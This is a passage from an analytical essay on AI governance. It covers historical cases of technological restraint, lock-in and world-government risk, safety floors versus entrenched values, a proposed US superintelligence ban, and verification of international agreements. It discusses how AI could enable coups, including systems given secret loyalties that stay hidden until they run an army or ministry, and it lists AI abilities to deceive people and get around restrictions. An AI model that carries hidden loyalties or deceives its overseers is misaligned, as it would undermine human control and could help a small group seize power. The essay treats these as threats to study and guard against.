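Strong social norms backed by ordinary regulation sustained restraint in these cases, often for decades. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something useful. These cases count against the premise that only hard-to-repeal rules can restrain people. However, Korzekwa doubts that anyone was strongly tempted to break the norms, because the benefits would have been spread across society and a company might not have captured much of them.

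Norms can also weaken quickly. Geoengineering research was close to taboo until 2006, when the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold within two years. Such norms may also have blocked technologies that would have done more good than harm. Korzekwa thinks public support for current nuclear safety rules is badly mistaken.

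### What separates the cases

Legal entrenchment explains little about which of the three arms agreements and the ozone protocol lasted. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country can leave on one year's notice once it has been a member for four years, yet none has left. The Washington treaty allowed no ordinary exit before the end of 1936, but Japan left as soon as it could. Members stayed in the ozone agreement because they had little to gain by leaving, whereas Japan expected to gain a great deal.

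As in the earlier game between two companies, the gain from cheating and the chance of detection both mattered. Biological weapons offered the Soviet Union a military option that it could keep secret. Battleships were valuable but hard to hide, so Japan gave formal notice of withdrawal instead of trying to build a secret fleet. CFCs offered cheaters only a modest profit and left detectable traces in the air.

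Rural producers who were not bound by guild rules weakened many urban guilds. The Tokugawa government avoided outside competition for two centuries because Japan was isolated. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join.

The guilds and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both favoured those who already had an advantage. This helped them last, since powerful members had a reason to enforce the rules, but it doesn't always make an agreement easier to reach. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to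 each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Six cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most. The Montreal Protocol had nearly all of them in its favour, so its success can't show how an agreement would fare with only some of them.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In some respects AI is easier to control than biological weapons. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could therefore monitor the training of the most powerful models, much as they monitor nuclear materials, but that this may become harder as chips spread.

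Copying is a bigger problem for AI than it was in any of the six historical cases. Countries could destroy a battleship by scrapping it, but a trained model is a file that fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. If a dangerous model already existed, its owner might be unable to prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy.

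Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, then after three years at the slow rate it would take about 3,700 of the same chips to train it in the same time. At the fast rate, one chip would be enough. A fixed limit on computing power could become useless much faster than a fixed limit on battleships did.

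Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. This challenges the premise that enforcement can stay narrow. A ban on training very large models affects a few companies, but a ban on discovering more efficient methods starts to resemble the guilds' control over how people worked. Scientists have accepted such limits before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes research bans of this kind, cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The biologists were a small community, though, and did not have billions of dollars invested in continuing.

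The private gain from defecting is also larger for AI. Maas notes that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and offered no profitable uses along the way, whereas AI companies can sell every improved model. Narrower or less autonomous systems might reduce the temptation to defect, as substitutes did for CFCs, if they could provide most of the benefits, but nobody knows how much customers would have to give up.

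AI may also leave less room for failure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as a success even though a few countries have built nuclear weapons outside it. Korzekwa points out that the danger from most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. In that case, a rule only as effective as the nuclear treaty would not be enough.

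These differences make history a poor guide to how long an AI rule would last. It is more useful for spotting weaknesses in a proposed rule, such as rivals the rule doesn't bind or breaches nobody could detect.

| Case | What it froze | Who enforced it | How long it held | Cost or displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa firearms | Use of guns against people | Shoguns, domains and villages | About 250 years | Outdated weapons when foreign fleets arrived |
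| Craft guilds | Entry, prices and techniques | Town and state governments | Centuries | Excluded workers, slower innovation, production outside guild control |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Capital ships | Members watching each other | 1922–1936 | Competition in cruisers |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Number of nuclear-armed countries | Inspectors, sanctions and pressure | Since 1970, with a few exceptions | Lasting inequality between members |
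| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | Nobody with power to inspect | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it | Advantage to a secret violator |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Governments, through trade limits and funding | Since 1989, with some illegal production | Substitutes that warmed the climate |

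## The charge that this justifies indefinite control

Supporters of the guilds defended their powers by pointing to the incompetent workers who would otherwise cheat the public. Critics of entrenched AI safety institutions fear something similar on a larger scale, an authority that exists to hold back competition and can always point to the competition it is holding back. Their charge is an argument with five steps:

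1. A power that restrains competition is justified for as long as competition would otherwise destroy what people value.
2. Competition could always start again, so the threat never ends.
3. The people who hold the power judge whether the threat persists.
4. Therefore the power never has to expire.
5. Any incumbent could reason in the same way, so the argument proves too much.

An argument proves too much if it also supports conclusions that its advocates reject. A king could say that rival claimants would fight over an empty throne. A ruling party could say that elections reward politicians who will promise anything. Both would be describing real competition that does harm. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill observes that giving up power can look reckless to those who have it. Liberal democrats and fascists each worry that the other will take over one day.

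Experience may never settle whether an authority is still needed, and its officials' jobs depend on the answer. If it has run for twenty years without a catastrophe, they can credit the rule, and if there has been a catastrophe, they can say they needed more power.

The second step is true of some threats and not others. Agents with different values could go on competing indefinitely, so a power justified by value erosion in general has no natural end. But a race to build AI that nobody knows how to control stops being dangerous in that way once researchers learn how to control it. Amodei wanted a slowdown to give researchers time to work on that problem. The charge is therefore much stronger against the broad argument from value erosion than against a rule aimed at one danger.

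### How temporary power becomes permanent

Rulers can stay in power indefinitely without ever having a method that would work for centuries. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They can use those years to make a further 20 likely, and use the 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this process lock-in escape velocity.

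Because each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, the leaders' chance of staying in power falls slowly over time. Suppose they have a 90% chance of getting through each stage. They then have about a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving three stages, which take 70 years, and about a 35% chance of surviving ten, which take 10,230 years. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each decade would have a 48% chance of lasting 70 years and practically no chance of lasting 10,230. No past government has kept doubling its security like this, but MacAskill thinks AI could make it possible.

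What the leaders control can also grow. In MacAskill's account, agreeing at first only on some minimal moral norms might lead to much fuller lock-in. Widespread surveillance, for example, could help a government stop a biological attack and also help it stay in power. This is one reason to care how narrow a safety rule is. Inspecting a few large data centres would give a government little help against its opponents, but monitoring what everyone does on their own computer would help it a great deal.

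Governments have usually faced pressure from outside. Foreign armies have overthrown them, and their citizens have compared their lives with those of people abroad, or left. A world government would face no such pressure, so MacAskill expects global institutions to last longer even without a dictator. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Internal opposition might disappear as well. MacAskill writes that if most new minds are AI systems, a dictator could have them designed to approve of the regime and would not need to watch or punish anyone.

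In a book chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He thought one way this could happen was for exaggerated fears of doom to become the rationale for a world government.

Spread evenly over a thousand years, 5% is about 0.005% a year, a hundredth of the capture risk assumed in the earlier model of erosion and capture. But Caplan's estimate was for a world with no global enforcer, and the risk should be higher once one exists. He called the figure a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over this scenario. He also thought most of the dangers a world government might prevent were small, and of all the catastrophes in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause.

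A small group might also seize a single country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways AI could make this easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal to them personally.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that stayed hidden until the systems were running an army or a ministry.
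- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

Some safety policies would make exclusive access more likely. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, mergers between AI companies reduce the danger from racing. But mergers also leave fewer rivals with systems good enough to detect or resist a plot. A government that licensed only two laboratories might reduce the danger from racing while increasing the danger of a successful plot.

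### The charge against the AI companies

In September 2026 critics directed the charge at Amodei's proposal that AI companies pace themselves. One was Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University and has long criticised technology executives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and says Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage.

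Karpf focuses on the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, he expects they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic.

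This is slightly unfair to Amodei, who did ask governments to require evaluators at every leading company. But Karpf's point is that Anthropic had already agreed to have them, so the requirement would have changed little for the company. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is some evidence against Karpf's view.

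Karpf proposes adversarial government regulation. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that companies would slow down on their own if they were liable whenever their products hacked a website. David Sacks, who has little else in common with Karpf, also favors liability. He prefers it to a system in which the government approves models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

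Liability should appeal to anyone worried about permanent control, because courts act only when someone brings a case, and no agency has to decide who may build what. However, no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the harms that advocates of entrenchment worry about most.

Other supporters of regulation distrust the companies' part in writing it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued in the left-leaning *New Republic* that rules are necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to provide them. In October, a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices was leaked. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, found it unacceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill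 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft only put into legislative language ideas the company had promoted for months.

*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, made the harsher accusation that the real motive for the slowdown was "maintaining market dominance". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies could absorb the cost of tests and audits more easily than newcomers could.

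The Global Times has an obvious interest. Amodei's essay supported limits on chip exports to China and stronger measures against copying American models, and much of the newspaper's article promotes Chinese open models. But Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A plan that preserves the leader's position may still be a good safety plan, but a country in second place has reason to read it as the newspaper did. Liu's point about costs is also sound regardless of who makes it, as the guilds' entry fees show.

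### Who defines the danger

Other critics object to who gets to define a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the most influential work in the field of existential risk combines three uncommon beliefs: that people should aim to become something more than human, that a future with more happy beings is better, and that the distant future usually matters most. Under the field's original definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Most people would probably not call such a society a catastrophe. The field's researchers work mainly at a few elite universities, and billionaires provide much of their funding.

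Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a long discussion about what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. Their reply is a problem for the claim that a safety rule merely keeps options open, because whoever picks the options worth protecting has already made part of the choice about the future.

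Cremer and Kemp also warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to danger by taking emergency powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the basis for lasting mass surveillance. Nuclear weapons led the country to give the president sole power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had more deaths, even after allowing for how severe the disasters were. This doesn't show that the provisions caused the deaths, since governments may use more powers when things are going badly for reasons the study didn't measure.

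Cremer and Kemp's clearest example of where fear of extinction might lead is a 2019 paper by Bostrom. He argues that if a technology ever made it easy to devastate civilisation, survival might require constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through a wearable tag with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp object that the powerful states and technology companies that would run such a system create many of the dangers themselves.

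Yet Cremer and Kemp are open to restraint. They complain that researchers dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly, and they would like ordinary citizens to decide, through assemblies and votes, which risks to take. Their criticism is therefore a reason to prefer a ban that the public chooses to a permanent security agency that experts design. But such assemblies can't include future people, who would live longest with an irreversible decision.

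### Replies to the charge

Karpf, Cremer and Kemp all want to slow some technologies down, so they disagree with advocates of entrenchment mainly about who should hold the power. An absence of rules also leaves a few people in charge. Nobody elected the heads of the leading AI companies, and the winner of an unrestrained race would be unelected too. Karpf calls the present race between a handful of unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. A critic who rejects an authority because of who would hold the power has to show that it would be less accountable than the people who would otherwise decide.

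A second reply is that someone's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Alexander has warned about AI for many years and is not neutral either, but the survey doesn't depend on his opinion. It is evidence against the claim that companies invented the danger, but not against the claim that they are writing rules to suit themselves, which executives could do even if they sincerely believe the danger is real.

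Advocates can also limit the power itself by restricting its scope, dividing it among several holders and setting an end date. MacAskill describes how two countries might divide it. Each would build its military and police AI to obey a shared treaty and let the other verify this, so neither would need to rule the other.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, doubt that a world authority is needed. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each can leave to catch a hare. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will. In the earlier game between two companies, a company gained more by breaking the agreement alone than by keeping it. In a stag hunt it would gain less,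 so companies that trusted each other would hold back without the threat of punishment. If AI developers see their situation this way, the case for a powerful enforcer is much weaker. But a developer who expected to win the race and survive it would not see it this way, and neither would a power-maximising agent.

Carlsmith favours some limits on competition but insists on acknowledging what they involve. He compares the harshest of them to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. He also warns that people who favour control tend to imagine their own ideal version of it, when they might get a tyrannical or merely incompetent one. The charge therefore remains an objection to limiting competition, to be weighed against the harms of leaving it unrestrained.

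### What would stop every incumbent from using the argument

To justify a safety institution without also justifying kings and guilds, the argument needs a further premise that the institution can satisfy and they can't.

One possible test is whether the power exists to prevent a named hazard. This excludes a ruler who only says that rivals would be worse, but not the guilds, which named bad workmanship. Outsiders must also be able to tell when the hazard has passed, and they couldn't with "value erosion". Amodei named a more specific hazard, a group of AI agents able to take over the entire internet. Researchers could in principle establish that new models no longer behave that way, though an authority could then name another hazard.

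A numerical limit could define the hazard more precisely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, such as 1% existential risk per company per month. The project warns that such a limit would take time to prepare and be hard to implement well. Much would also depend on who sets it. A company at the example limit would run a risk of about 11% a year, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30% a year, which many voters would surely reject.

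Another candidate is an outside judge of whether the threat persists. Landemore and Tang say that evaluators hired by the laboratories, applying limits the laboratories chose, could never reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and states. A panel of a guild's customers and the workers it excluded would probably have ruled against the guild. But a judge of AI risk needs information that only the developers have, and people who depend on an authority for their evidence may end up repeating its conclusions. Under a world government, an outside judge would be hard to find.

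Or the power could end unless the authority holding it shows, at each renewal, that it is still needed. This helps only if the authority can fail to win renewal. Suppose renewal comes up every five years, and the authority can persuade its judges 90% of the time even after the threat has passed. It can then expect nine unnecessary renewals, or 45 more years in power. If it could persuade them only half the time, it could expect one unnecessary renewal, or five more years.

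None of these conditions would work against leaders on the path to lock-in escape velocity, who could spend their first ten years choosing the judges and rewriting the definition of the hazard. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the holders can't use their power to influence whether they keep it. Kings fail this test because they command the army, and the guilds failed it because they paid rulers to enforce their rules. An AI inspectorate might pass if it had no police, no control over its own budget or judges, and no advanced AI of its own.

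Such an inspectorate would also be easier to abolish by mistake, or under pressure from the companies it inspected. If competition is a permanent threat, an inspectorate that needs periodic renewal will probably lose a vote while the threat remains. Advocates have to accept that risk along with these conditions, because otherwise they have no good answer to the charge that any incumbent could use the same argument to keep power.

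## Minimal safety floors and substantive values

An AI inspectorate would need a rule to enforce, even if it had no police and no say over its own judges. The rule could be a safety floor, a short list of forbidden catastrophic acts such as releasing an engineered pandemic. The alternative is to entrench value content, a substantive view of what a good future is, in an institution or an AI system. A constitution that told an AI police force to promote human flourishing would have value content, because the AI couldn't obey it without deciding what flourishing is.

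A floor sorts acts into forbidden and permitted and doesn't rank the permitted ones. Value content ranks outcomes, so it affects every choice.

### Three tests

The wording of a rule doesn't always reveal which kind it is, but these questions help:

- Acceptance: could people with opposed ideals all accept the rule?
- Acts: does it name forbidden acts or required ends?
- Application: can officials apply it without judging what a good life is?

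The earlier model of erosion and capture makes the acceptance test more exact, because the share of good futures that a rule closes off depends on whose values define a good future. A safety floor closes off a small share by anyone's values, while a rule that entrenches substantive values closes off a small share by some people's values and a large share by others'.

The acts test matters because anyone can obey a thousand prohibitions at once by doing nothing. Requiring officials to pursue an end sets no limit on how much they interfere. An official who must maximise welfare, for example, always has a reason to interfere a bit more.

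### Rawls, Nozick and viatopia

The acceptance test resembles the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, which he developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In such a consensus, people who disagree about religion and morality support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might support religious toleration because they think forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they think the state should stay out of religion.

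Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that holds only while neither side can win. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other in this way, and either side would have stopped once it was strong enough. A rule backed by an overlapping consensus can survive a change in the balance of power, so it needs less entrenchment. The rules that most need entrenching are therefore often the ones that fail the acceptance test.

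Rawls counted only "reasonable" doctrines, those whose followers are willing to offer others fair terms. Someone still has to decide who is reasonable, which was also a difficulty for Waldron.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for any single community to be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like. A community may be as strict as its members accept, but it may not invade its neighbours or stop anyone from leaving. A central authority enforces those limits and otherwise leaves the communities alone. Nozick conceded that "imperialistic" utopians, who want to force everyone into one pattern, would reject the framework.

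MacAskill (2025) calls a good intermediate state "viatopia" and, in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, defines it as a society "on-track to achieve some near-best outcome, whatever that may be". Such a society can still reach many good futures, and its members needn't know yet which is best. He thinks they might get there through short pauses for reflection that they extend as needed.

Viatopia is a higher standard than a minimal safety floor, since a society that avoided every catastrophe could still drift towards mediocrity. Its definition also rests on the assumption that some outcomes are much better than most others and that people can find them by thinking. Someone who believes that scripture has already settled which outcomes are best may see little point in searching for them.

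### Weapons, growth and control

A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons comes closest to passing every test. Almost all religions and political movements could accept it. The exceptions are groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and a floor doesn't require their consent. Inspectors would have to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, which is a hard technical judgement but not a moral one.

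The wording of a rule still matters. A rule against any AI that could help design a weapon forbids an ability that medical researchers may want in a model, whereas a rule against using AI to design a weapon forbids only the act.

A ban on creating power-maximising agents is a less clear case. It prohibits an act, but an inspector could enforce it only by finding out what an agent values for its own sake. A program that accumulates money for its owner may behave for years like one that values money for its own sake. The ban also has no obvious cut-off, since many people and companies value money or influence partly as ends in themselves. And it takes a side on which ends agents may have. Hanson might well object to that, since he expects our descendants to value reproduction directly and is mostly willing to accept it.

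Limits on growth, by contrast, are easy to apply but hard to agree on. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that countries could agree to cap the number of chips or power stations they build each year. He also proposes limits on claiming resources in space, which could include a treaty clause that allows travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement or for verified scientific purposes.

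A limit can favor some values over others even if it mentions none and an inspector can check it without judging what makes a life good, for example by counting power stations. A permanent limit on expansion into space would rule out nearly everything hoped for by someone who thinks a future with more happy beings is better, but almost nothing hoped for by someone content with a fair and sustainable Earth. Requiring approval for expansion is milder because later people could still allow it, though a treaty that gave every country a veto might amount to a permanent ban.

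A rule that humans must always control AI would settle the moral status of AI systems in advance, even though it sounds like the most basic safety floor. MacAskill considers giving AI systems welfare rights, and economic rights under which they would own themselves and companies would have to pay for their labour. He lists AI rights among the questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide. Permanent control wrongs nobody if AI systems never have experiences, but if some do, the rule could condemn them to something like hereditary servitude, enforced by a constitution designed to be hard to change.

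The acceptance test can't resolve this case because it depends on whether everyone could accept the rule, and whether "everyone" includes AI systems is in dispute. Safety is a good reason for human control while nobody can verify AI systems' goals, but it doesn't justify making that control permanent.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would set something like a safety floor. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. In some cases, violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but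 it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

"Permanently" here means only that the ban has no end date. A later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, so the law wouldn't be entrenched as a constitution is. The new department might still defend it against repeal, as pensioners defend Social Security.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Few ideals require such a system, so a ban on it comes close to passing the acceptance test. The second covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, however it behaves, so it would ban even a machine that cured diseases and obeyed every order. Officials could apply this rule neutrally,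 using a set of examinations and no view about the good life, but the many people who hope for such a machine could not accept it.

Small changes in wording could matter a lot. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model could meet that description long before it outperformed people at most tasks.

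The broadest part of the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

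Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories develop today. The sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and automate research, so the objection looks sound. Judging by the bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, deception alone might be enough to outlaw most models. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

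The sponsors have a serious reason for banning abilities instead of acts. A system that could disempower humanity could presumably also stop anyone from enforcing a law against doing so, and a ban on the act alone would come too late. Laws already forbid private citizens to keep certain explosives, whatever they plan to do with them. But a law that applies earlier must also forbid more things that most people would use harmlessly.

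Stan reports that the pause applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and ends once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Applying this threshold takes hardly any judgement, but as methods improve, developers could reach the same ability with less computing power and so escape the pause. A list of traits wouldn't become obsolete in that way, but officials would have to decide what counts as deceiving someone.

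Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That bill would be narrower, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement. The existing bill mentions the term once without defining it, according to Reason.

### What a thin floor lets through

Most of these rules have a narrower version that more people could accept, but each narrower version leaves a gap.

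| Broad rule | Narrower version | What the narrower version permits |
|---|---|---|
| No AI may be able to help design biological weapons | Nobody may use AI to design one | Capable models that someone could steal or misuse in secret |
| Nobody may create a power-maximising agent | No AI may copy itself or acquire resources without its owner's consent | Owners who want unlimited growth |
| Nobody may settle space | Settlers need international approval | Settlement that governments approve and later people regret |
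| Humans must always control AI | No AI may seize control by force or deception | People handing over control bit by bit because it pays |
| Nobody may build superintelligence | Nobody may build a system able to disempower humanity | Many weaker systems that together leave people with little influence |

Much of what the right-hand column permits is value erosion. A company that replaces its managers with AI commits no catastrophic act, and neither does a government that stops needing its citizens' taxes. Nozick's framework has the same gap. A community devoted to growth could gain most resources, as the careless actors did in the earlier growth example, without invading a neighbour or stopping anyone from leaving.

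A safety floor strict enough to prevent competitive value erosion would have to limit how fast anyone may grow, or which jobs AI may do. The people setting it would be deciding that human work, privacy or rough equality is worth keeping even if output is lower, which is a judgment about what a good future contains.

Suppose the 2% yearly risk in the earlier model consists of a 0.5% risk of sudden catastrophe and a 1.5% risk of slow erosion. A thin floor prevents only the catastrophes. It rules out 1% of good futures, whatever values are used to judge them, and adds only a 0.1% yearly risk of capture because enforcing it takes little power. A thick floor prevents both hazards but adds a 0.5% yearly risk of capture. It rules out 5% of good futures as judged by a humanist, but 60% as judged by someone who hopes that AI will succeed humanity.

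| Rule | Still open after 50 years, humanist's count | Still open after 50 years, count of someone who hopes for AI successors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Thin floor | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Thick floor | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Both people gain slightly from the thin floor. The thick floor would be far better for the humanist but worse than no floor for the other person. If sudden catastrophe made up 1.5 points of the risk and slow erosion only 0.5, the thin floor would score 0.73 and the humanist would have almost no reason to ask for more. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the case for a thick floor depends on most of the danger coming from slow erosion, and nobody knows whether it does.

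### The case for stopping at the floor

Past generations were confident about values that their descendants later found abhorrent. The US Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause before then. If the founders had chosen a later date and had an AI to enforce it, their successors might have had no way to correct them.

Defenders of a thin floor can add that slow erosion leaves time for ordinary laws. A legislature can tax automation or protect privacy, then repeal the law if it proves to be a mistake. A catastrophe leaves no chance to correct mistakes, so on this view only catastrophic risks need rules that are hard to repeal.

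That reply works only if people keep enough power to pass the laws, and losing that power is part of erosion. A possible compromise is for the safety floor to also prohibit acts that take away people's ability to change the rules. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several providers so that no single supplier could deliver an army. An absolute monarch wouldn't accept all of this, so even the compromise favours some political ideals over others. It also doesn't address power that people give away willingly.

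### The case for choosing values

Advocates of value content answer that doing nothing about erosion isn't neutral either, because it leaves the choice of values to whoever grows fastest.

Values might also help after a safety floor has failed. MacAskill argues that if an AI with some concern for humanity took power, it might do so without violence and leave people a flourishing, sovereign society on Earth while it controlled resources elsewhere. An AI trained only to obey a list of prohibitions would have no such concern to guide it once it had broken them. While people remain in charge, an AI adviser with good character could also object to a selfish or reckless order, as a decent human adviser would.

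But somebody has to choose that character. If one company trains the adviser that most governments use, its opinions could spread further than those of any party or church. Several companies with different ideas of good character would reduce that danger, as long as competition didn't reward the most flattering adviser.

### Whether any floor is neutral

A more radical view holds that even minimal safety floors express substantive values, and that calling them "floors" merely hides the values of the people who wrote them. Every list of catastrophes leaves out something that some people consider catastrophic. People kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, and someone who thinks animal suffering matters as much as human suffering would put that at the top of the list. Even a rule against human extinction rests on a disputed value judgment, because some philosophers believe that bringing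 people into existence harms them.

Rawls had conceded part of this. He distinguished neutrality of aim, where a state does not set out to favour any one view of life, from neutrality of effect, where its laws do not help some views spread and others decline. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A ban on superintelligence written only to keep people alive would still disappoint those who hoped to merge with machines, and their number would probably shrink over time.

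If no rule is neutral, the tests can only measure how partial a rule is. That is still useful, since a rule that excludes 1% of the futures one group wants and 3% of those another group wants is easier to justify to both than one that excludes 5% and 60%. Whoever writes a floor therefore owes an explanation to the people it restricts most. Someone who wanted an AI successor loses that future for as long as the rule lasts, while someone who wants farm animals on the list keeps whatever ordinary politics had already given them and can go on campaigning.

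## Verified agreements as an alternative to lock-in

Even a minimal safety floor needs an authority to enforce it against people who want to drop it. The alternative is an agreement that any party may leave, but that lasts because each can verify that the others are complying. If such agreements restrained competitors well enough, the claim that only durable enforcement can stop value erosion would be false.

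Such agreements depend on verification, which means checking that the parties do what they promised. In the earlier game between two companies, restraint was easier to sustain if each could detect the other's cheating sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that countries may be unable to make a deal they would all prefer if none can tell whether the others are complying. For example, new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

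With AI, a slow check on compliance may be almost useless. Suppose an agreement halves the pace of development, and one country secretly carries on at full speed. It gains half a month of progress every month. If the other countries find out after two months, they are one month behind and can return to full speed having lost little. If they find out after two years, they are a year behind and may never catch up.

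Some agreements are much easier to check than others. Harack and colleagues gave these ratings in 2025:

| Agreement | Verifiable now | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
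| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a country that shares knowledge or chips has to accept that the recipient might misuse them. A rule that slows AI development would mostly concern data centres. On this assessment, nobody could therefore verify it properly today, but a few years of work might make that possible.

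### Accounting for chips and data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure monitored chips do only permitted work.

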